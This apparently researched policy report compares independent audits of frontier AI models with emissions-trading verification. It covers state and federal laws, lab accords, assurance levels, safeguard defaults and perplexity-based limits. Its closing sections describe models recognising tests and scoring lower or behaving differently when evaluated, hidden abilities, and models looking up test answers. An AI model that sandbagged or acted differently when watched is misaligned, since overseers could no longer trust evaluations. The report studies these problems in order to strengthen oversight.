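SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. By 2028 the agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI model. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency will consult working groups that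 include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those companies will therefore help set the standards for their own assessors, although the agency makes the final decision.

A developer might voluntarily hire one of these verifiers to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone claims that a model harmed them, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit is not conclusive.

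### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut enacted its AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. Under the pilot in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the consumer protection department will approve at most five verification organisations, and developers can choose whether to take part.

Each applicant names the risks it wants to verify and, for each one, proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. The department and the applicant then sign an agreement that fixes the scope and minimum standards. In emissions trading, the regulator sets the method instead. Letting verifiers propose the standard makes sense while nobody knows the best one, and five organisations might produce several methods worth comparing. But it also gives verifiers a reason to propose standards that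 their future clients can easily pass.

Connecticut has a partial answer to that problem. The commissioner can suspend an organisation if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious fault in the organisation's methods. EU accreditation bodies mainly assess a verifier's competence and procedures, whereas Connecticut's commissioner can also consider what happened after the verification. The commissioner can act only on harms that come to light, though, and a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for years if nobody uses it.

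The law also limits a developer's use of verification as evidence to private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and to the risk that the verifier covered. The developer can't use it to defend itself against the state, or in any lawsuit if it misled the verifier. If the developer makes an important change to a verified model, such as training it on new data, the verifier must reassess the model and may suspend its verification. The University of Connecticut will report on the pilot by 31 January 2029.

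Virginia has not set up any auditing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, includes Virginia's HB 797 alongside the Californian and Illinois laws, but the act only orders a study. The act, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to assess whether a framework for independent verifiers is feasible, including whether risk can be measured. The commission had to consider licensing only if it first recommended such a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

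### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation. The audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify the verification organisations. This would make the Center the closest American equivalent of the EU's accreditation bodies.

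Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The sponsors combined these duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, which might have stopped Illinois from starting its audits in 2028. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

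Obernolte and others introduced the part about the most capable models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It keeps the independent audits and adjusts duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under Illinois's engrossed bill, a developer could comply by following a federal law of this kind instead, provided that law's audit and incident-reporting rules were at least equivalent.

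The White House took a faster, voluntary route. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with four safety commitments but no dates. In early December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
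- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The order of these steps is odd compared with emissions trading, where a verifier starts work after the regulator has approved the monitoring plan. These auditors could arrive a month before the standards they might be expected to check. This could be useful if they help to expose gaps in the standards, but it would create a conflict of interest if the same firm wrote the standards and then audited them. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, and face no legal penalty for missing a deadline. The accord will probably produce audits sooner than any of the state laws, but its deadlines cover only the hiring of auditors.

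### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies had already given outsiders access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

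In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test and study AI models, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These voluntary terms at Anthropic and OpenAI handle publication better than the Illinois law does, because the assessor writes for the public directly and the company has less opportunity to soften the conclusions. Under the Illinois law, the company publishes the auditor's report and its own summary of the findings. A delay could still matter under the voluntary terms, because a warning published three months after a model goes on sale is of little use to its first customers.

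The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which no law obliges the company to renew. METR has said in the past that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. That removes the usual source of bias when clients pay their auditors, but METR still needs access to do its work, so it could have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. The announced terms for OpenAI's assessors cover scope, redaction and timing, but not fees.

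### How far an audit can be trusted

Outsiders can say they have "assessed" a model after a week with the public version or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves, based largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
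|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for the most capable AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
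| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. At the first level, an auditor might test the model that customers use and read the developer's account of its own tests. At the second, the auditor could also examine internal records, interview staff and ask whether employees use a more capable version. At the fourth, the auditor would need strong evidence that the developer had not hidden a model or shown the auditor a different one.

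A higher level means more confidence in an audit's conclusions, not a safer model. For example, an AAL-2 audit could conclude with some confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels also differ from "limited" and "reasonable" assurance in emissions trading, which describe how thoroughly a verifier has looked for errors. AI auditors have few outside records comparable to the fuel invoices that an EU emissions verifier can check.

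Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because updates to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A plant's verified total for 2026 stays valid because those emissions have already happened. An annual AI audit, like the one in Illinois, can go out of date because the company may release several new models before the next audit starts.

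Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. However, the proposals would restrict auditors, for example by making them disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer.

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, introduced AEF-1, a separate standard for the terms on which assessors agree to work. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. AEF-1 is voluntary, so an assessor that ignores it does not lose a licence, but it could still help assessors negotiate. If the main organisations all insist on the same minimum, a developer can't get easier terms by threatening to use another assessor. Readers could then use the assurance levels to judge how much an evaluation carried out on those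 terms can prove.

### AI audits compared with emissions verification

The AI arrangements have copied outside checking from emissions trading, but much less of the system that supports it. No outside authority approves a developer's test plan in advance, so an auditor who confirms that the developer followed its plan may be confirming that it met a standard it chose itself. Accreditation of AI auditors has hardly begun. Illinois audits start in January 2028. California's criteria for verifiers are due the same month, and its register opens a year later.

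The consequences of a bad report also differ. An EU operator can't transfer allowances until its report is satisfactory. Under the Illinois bill, a developer whose auditor finds serious deviations must publish the finding but can keep selling the model.

| | EU emissions trading | EU AI code | Illinois | California | Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan? | The national authority, in advance | Nobody in advance; the developer sends its framework to the AI Office | The developer | The developer | The developer |
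| Who accredits the checker? | A national accreditation body | Nobody; the code describes the qualifications | Nobody; the bill requires "demonstrated competence" | A state agency designates verifiers and registers auditors | Nobody |
| Who chooses the checker? | The operator | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Who pays? | The operator | The code leaves this open | The developer | The developer | METR has refused fees in the past; the terms for others are unclear |
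| Who publishes? | The authorities publish verified totals | The developer, in summary and only where needed | The developer, with redactions | Nobody has to | The assessor, after any redactions by the developer |
| Who penalises? | The authorities fine operators; accreditation bodies suspend verifiers | The European Commission can fine developers | The attorney general can sue developers | The agency can remove auditors from the register | Nobody |

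## Which parts of emissions verification could be used in AI testing

An emissions verifier can rely on a regulator-approved monitoring plan, prescribed methods, documented data and an accreditor that inspects verifiers. Developers have tried equivalents of some of these on AI, nearly always under voluntary company policies. Equivalents of the rest have only been proposed.

### A test plan approved in advance

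A regulator could require a developer to submit a test plan before the developer knows how the model performs. The plan would list the dangerous capabilities to look for, the tasks, the software tools, the number of attempts and the scores that count as a warning. The developer would need approval to change the plan, so it could not switch to an easier test after seeing a worrying result.

The nearest thing to a trial was the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, which relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and it thought predefined tests could miss new risks.

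This is a serious objection, because a test that was hard for models in spring may be too easy by autumn. A regulator could partly address it by approving the procedure instead of the tasks. The plan would set a minimum effort for elicitation and require the developer to report every result, but let it add harder tasks. No outside regulator has tried this. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors define the tests and criteria themselves. That takes the choice away from the developer, but two auditors might then test similar models differently.

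### Stricter tests for more capable models

EU emissions rules require larger plants to use more accurate methods. Similarly, every AI model might go through cheap automated tests, and only the most capable would need weeks of work by experts. Anthropic has used a version of this approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), under which a short assessment first established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its "effective compute" had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both would be enough.

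An emissions authority can classify a plant by the tonnes it emitted in earlier years, but a new model's capabilities aren't known before it is tested. Laws therefore use stand-ins such as the computing power used in training. Brundage and colleagues warn that such measures can miss later stages of training and the computing power a model uses while answering, which have both become more important. A specialised biology model could also be dangerous even if it scores poorly on general tests. A short screening test for every model would catch some of these cases.

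### Records that an auditor can follow

The operator of a heating plant must document each figure from the weighbridge to the annual total. A developer could similarly log the exact model version, instructions, tools and score for every test run, along with its reason for discarding any run. An auditor could then trace a published score back to the test runs that produced it.

Developers already keep some of these records, because test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that a model with web access may look up the answers to a test and score well without having the ability being tested. It also calls test results a lower bound, since the model might show more ability with better instructions or longer runs.

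The auditor must also know that the tested model is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes running the test in a secure area of a chip, which could confirm that the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) match the released version's. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a hostile government. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface.

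Good records can't rescue a bad test, because an auditor who follows them can confirm only that the developer ran the test as logged.

### Checking where errors are most likely

An EU verifier does the most testing where errors are likely and the operator's own checks are weak. An AI auditor might likewise spend two weeks on biological tests that a single team designed, ran and graded without review, and two days on a well-controlled coding test.

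Outside assessors already set priorities, though more loosely than emissions verifiers do. Brundage and colleagues report that they choose models based partly on expected risk and partly on what they hope to learn. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on whether its models might commit sabotage, which is closer to an emissions verifier's work than running a separate test.

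Emissions verifiers have learned from years of audits where operators make mistakes, but AI auditors have little such experience. Brundage and colleagues know of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture, and little outside work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a defined threat. An auditor who checks only known risks will keep missing such areas, so it would make sense to reserve some time for randomly chosen ones.

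### Accreditation by type of risk

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, much as EU verifiers need accreditation for each group of industries. Assessors already specialise, with SecureBio working on biological risks, for example, and Apollo Research mainly on deception. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

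Accrediting AI testers is still only a proposal, apart from the first steps in state law. The main problem is that the field has not agreed on what a competent test looks like. An accreditor might end up rewarding tidy procedures, as the CDM's inspectors did when they checked staff qualifications and files. It could check competence more directly by giving applicants a model with a deliberately hidden ability and seeing which of them find it.

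### Sharing findings about auditors

EU accreditors and emissions authorities share their findings with each other every year. In AI testing, a regulator that discovered a capability that an auditor had missed would tell the accreditor, and the accreditor would warn the regulator about auditors whose work needed rechecking. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies need access to auditors' information as well as developers', because private firms do not always have a reason to share what they learn. They cite the Enron accounting scandal, in which auditors withheld information.

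This too is only a proposal. Assessors' contracts often limit what they may disclose, though a law could override those limits. A harder problem is that a report on a dangerous capability may show readers how to misuse it, so both offices would need staff with security clearance.

### Safeguards as the default for an untested capability

In the US sulphur market, operators with missing data had to report a substitute value that was unfavourable to them. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a model has a dangerous capability until thorough testing shows otherwise, and to require matching safeguards. The emissions rule only costs operators money, but the AI rule would also protect people if the model did have the capability.

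Anthropic's 2025 policy contained such a rule. To avoid stronger safeguards, the company had to show that it had identified the main threats, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the skills those threats required, and that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get the model to display those skills. It also had to forecast how much later improvements might raise the test results. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

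Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It was concerned that the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The safeguards included automatic filters on what users asked and what the model answered, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

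In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

In a later case, further tests confirmed a provisional judgement. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its forthcoming model Astra. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, the model could, without human direction, find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

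Developers have shown that the default is practicable, but in each case the company judged the evidence, chose the safeguards and could rewrite the rule. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the July 2025 launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own security standard, and that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of loosening its promises around the time of the release.

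### What the current frameworks promise

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help produce known types of chemical and biological weapons. For future capabilities, the policy replaces fixed lists of safeguards with a recommendation that every developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, because it fears that less careful rivals would then set the pace of AI development.

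Anthropic has also used a milder default. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but the judgement was more subjective than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Writing a report takes much less work than adding safeguards, so this default gives the company less reason to improve the test.

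OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, so a danger outside them triggers no default. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The sulphur market had no such exception, and a power station that lost its data could not report a lower figure on the grounds that another plant had lost its data too.

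### When a developer would rather test

The following example is invented, apart from one figure. A law requires safeguards against biological misuse unless thorough testing clears the model. The model costs $200 million a year to run, and the safeguards add 20%, or $40 million. The 20% comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, who reports a computing overhead of about that size for OpenAI's new monitoring. Thorough testing costs $3 million, including the delay to the release, and a developer whose model fails must add the full safeguards. Testing is then cheaper than accepting the default if:

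T + (1 − p) × F < D

T is the cost of the test, p is the developer's estimate of the chance that the model will pass, F is the cost of the full safeguards and D is the cost of the default. If the default is the full safeguards, F and D are both $40 million, and a developer saves money by testing whenever it thinks the chance of passing is above 7.5%.

Developer A is 90% confident that its model will pass. Developer B suspects that its model is dangerous and puts the chance at 20%.

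| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Default is the full safeguards ($40 million) | Tests: expected cost $7 million | Tests: expected cost $35 million |
| Default is lighter safeguards ($15 million) | Tests: expected cost $7 million | Accepts the default: $15 million |
| Default is a written report ($2 million) | Accepts the default: $2 million | Accepts the default: $2 million |
| Full default, but a $200,000 test that every model passes is enough | Runs the weak test: $200,000 | Runs the weak test: $200,000 |

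If lighter safeguards are the default, only developers more than 70% confident will test. Developer B skips the test and gets weaker protection than its model probably needs. A steel mill with unusually high emissions has the same reason to accept a mild default under the EU's carbon border charge.

The last row is more worrying, because the default looks strict but has no effect. A developer can run a weak test without being dishonest. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated the model. Under a strict rule, an evaluation with such gaps would count as missing, and the default would apply until the developer repeated it properly. Someone outside the company would have to decide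 how much elicitation is enough.

Strict defaults have drawbacks even when they work. Anthropic accepts that its filters may occasionally block legitimate requests. A small developer that can't afford thorough tests would have to pay for safeguards that its model may not need. Users can probably remove the safeguards from a model with publicly downloadable weights by training it further, so the default could amount to a ban on releasing such models.

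### Who could pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues write that philanthropy and the AI companies currently fund most assessors. They list several other ways to fund assessors, and the table adds the main weakness of each.

| Who pays | Why the payer might want accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover | They have little reason to pay for auditing risks they exclude or losses above the policy limit |
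| A fund run by a regulator | It does not depend on a favourable result | The regulator needs the budget and staff to choose well |
| A levy on the industry | No single developer controls the fee | An industry body that spends the money could favour its members |
| Businesses that use AI in high-risk work | They suffer if the model fails | They may care little about harm to outsiders |

A levy need not be large. Stein and colleagues put US revenue from generative AI at $25 billion in 2024. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $25 million, enough for 100 auditors at $250,000 each.

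All of these remain proposals for AI. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any one model because so little evidence exists on how well the alternatives work. Two co-authors work for an AI insurance company. The Gujarat experiment, one of the few direct tests, combined central payment with random assignment, higher fees and re-measurement.

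### Assignment with only a few assessors

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the most capable AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. An authority might have only one or two assessors left for a given job after excluding those with the wrong specialty or a conflict of interest.

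Random selection would then achieve little, but assignment could still help. If a public fund pays the assessor and the developer can't reject the assignment, the assessor loses neither income nor access by reporting bad results, even if it is the only candidate. The authority would have less power over a bad assessor, however, because if there were only two, suspending one would halve the available capacity.

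One way to widen the choice of evaluators is to assign individual people instead of firms. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that the experts can start quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia when no single one has all the necessary skills.

Nobody has tried compulsory assignment for frontier AI. Anthropic's current policy is a partial step. The company chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body the company set up, must approve them. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. A review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that could largely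 automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

### Random re-testing

A second team could repeat a random selection of a developer's tests, as the back-check teams in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of the model, so the second team could test the same model as the first. It should also be free to try harder than the first team, because repeating a weak test would only produce the same low score.

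Re-testing would give Developer B a reason not to run the $200,000 test. Suppose a re-test always finds any dangerous capability, and a developer caught by it must pay for the full safeguards and a fine. If the authority re-tests one model in five, the fine must be about $178 million before B prefers the thorough test. If it re-tests every model, a fine of $3.5 million is enough. Few developers make the most capable models, so re-testing all of those models may be more realistic than imposing enormous fines. Illinois's highest fine for a first violation, $1 million, would be too low in either case.

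Random re-testing of this kind is still an idea. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar check on how countries use their AI chips, in which a verifier would re-run part of the declared computing work in a data centre that both sides trust. They think such a data centre would be difficult to create. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it could require the company to give the second team access at the company's premises.

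### Public or private auditors

Stein and colleagues choose between public and private auditors by asking how critical an audit is, then who can do it efficiently. In the nine industries they studied, public bodies were heavily involved in certifying aircraft and checking the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private auditors did most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, where there was much more to check and less potential harm.

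On this reasoning, a public body would take part in testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Private firms could check whether the AI company follows its safety procedures, because such audits resemble established work in other industries. The regulator has a smaller role in emissions trading, where even the largest power station collects its own data.

The main difficulty is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. More than 70% of the auditing staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex medical products directly, are technical specialists. An AI regulator would need people with similar expertise and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Britain has gone furthest in recruiting such staff. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff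 and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less.

The division need not be permanent. In several of the nine industries, including aviation, public bodies learned from their access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. AI regulators could likewise start by carrying out the most dangerous tests themselves, then hand each one over to private firms when its method is stable enough for an accreditor to check. This sequence comes from other industries, though, and nobody yet knows whether AI tests will stay useful long enough to standardise.

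## Where the comparison between emissions and AI capabilities fails

A heating plant's emissions exist whether or not anyone measures them, and a tonne does the same damage whichever plant emits it. A verifier can therefore ask how far the reported number is from the true one. AI testing has no agreed quantity of this kind. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over whether one of their own internal measurements could serve as such a quantity.

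### Perplexity in place of tonnes

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

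Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. If a model is on average as unsure as someone guessing between four equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Developers usually quote the logarithm, also called the loss:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

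Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days before Altman and Brockman's statement. He published OpenAI's own scores and predicted further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

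Log-perplexity is an attractive measure because a computer can calculate it in the same way for every model, and because it has kept improving while models reached the top of many benchmarks. It may also show changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

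Comparing log-perplexity between companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is 140 for both. A company that splits the passage into 140 tokens reports a log-perplexity of 1.0, and one that splits it into 200 reports 0.7. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they seem to be right, since dividing by the number of words gives 1.4 for both models.

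The companies also use different test texts, with OpenAI's taken from its own codebase and Anthropic's from its own data. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily produce a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

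Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

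OpenAI's models support this objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

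According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned in its answer that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

Larsen and colleagues add that perplexity can be gamed. A developer close to the limit would want a worse score, much as a plant operator would want a lower emissions total. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss training data that makes a model slightly worse at predicting the test text and no worse at anything else.

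Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think companies and auditors could amend the rule as loopholes appear, and that a number is harder to game than a "safety case", a written argument that a system is safe enough. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's objections are mostly reasons to add those other measurements.

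Even if regulators could measure a model's perplexity exactly, they would learn little about its danger, because nobody knows how much risk comes with a fall of 0.01. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Climate policy also had to construct its unit. A tonne of methane causes roughly 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years but more than 80 times as much over 20, so governments had to choose a period. Climate scientists can calculate the warming over either one. AI regulators could agree on a convention too, but researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the risk at a given perplexity score.

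### Test scores as lower bounds

A heating plant's coal scales can read too high or too low, and calibration shows roughly by how much. Capability tests mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may be due to weak elicitation, such as poor prompts.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 model of that name, warns that outside evaluators with shallow access may miss an ability that users later find, because users have far more time and can apply newer techniques. Google DeepMind let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, which removes one cause of low scores.

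More repetitions do not solve the problem. If a model fails a task in all 100 trials, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. But at a 3% success rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has the same tools as the testers. A better tool might raise the success rate to 30%, and repeating the original test would not reveal this.

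A lower bound on a model's abilities can still be useful if the testers try much harder than any likely attacker to draw them out. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train a model further to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden. If the model still fails after that, the ability is probably absent or weak. Auditors would need deep access and a lot of computing power, and the result would be limited evidence of what the model could do with techniques nobody has invented yet.

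### What a 5% error could mean

EU verifiers cannot approve an emissions report with errors of more than 5%, or 2% at the largest plants. An AI regulator that wanted a similar threshold would first have to decide what the percentage applied to.

A percentage error can be calculated for an AI capability score, but it depends on where the scale's zero is set. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That is roughly 2% either way, which appears to match the standard for a large power station. However, the index has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the differences between models unchanged while reducing the error to about 1.4%. A plant's emissions total cannot be shifted in this way,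 because zero tonnes means no emissions.

The threshold could instead limit the share of faulty questions or wrongly recorded results in a test. An auditor could check this by sampling, and some well-known tests would fail. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years to compare models, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But a test could pass this check and still measure the wrong thing.

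The most useful limit would be on the chance that an auditor misses a dangerous ability. To estimate that chance, a regulator could give the auditor models with deliberately hidden abilities and count how many the auditor finds. The auditor would have to find the hidden ability in 59 out of 59 models to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. For a 2% limit, it would need 149 out of 149. Preparing that many models would be expensive, and the results would apply only to the kinds of ability the regulator thought to hide.

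The EU's materiality threshold limits the size of an error in a report, whereas a maximum miss rate limits how often a verdict is wrong but not how bad the consequences are when it is.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently during a test, whereas coal burns the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

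Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model recognises the test, because the testers can no longer assume that the two situations look alike to the model. The model might still have behaved just as well without recognising the test.

A model could also score lower because it recognises a test. Suppose a model completes 20 out of 100 coding tasks when they look like ordinary work, but only 12 when the same tasks look like a test for dangerous abilities. A tester who saw only the second result would understate the model's ability by 40%, far above any materiality threshold in emissions trading.

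Presenting the tasks both ways would reveal the gap but not its cause. The model might be hiding its ability, or it might be more cautious with work that looks dangerous.

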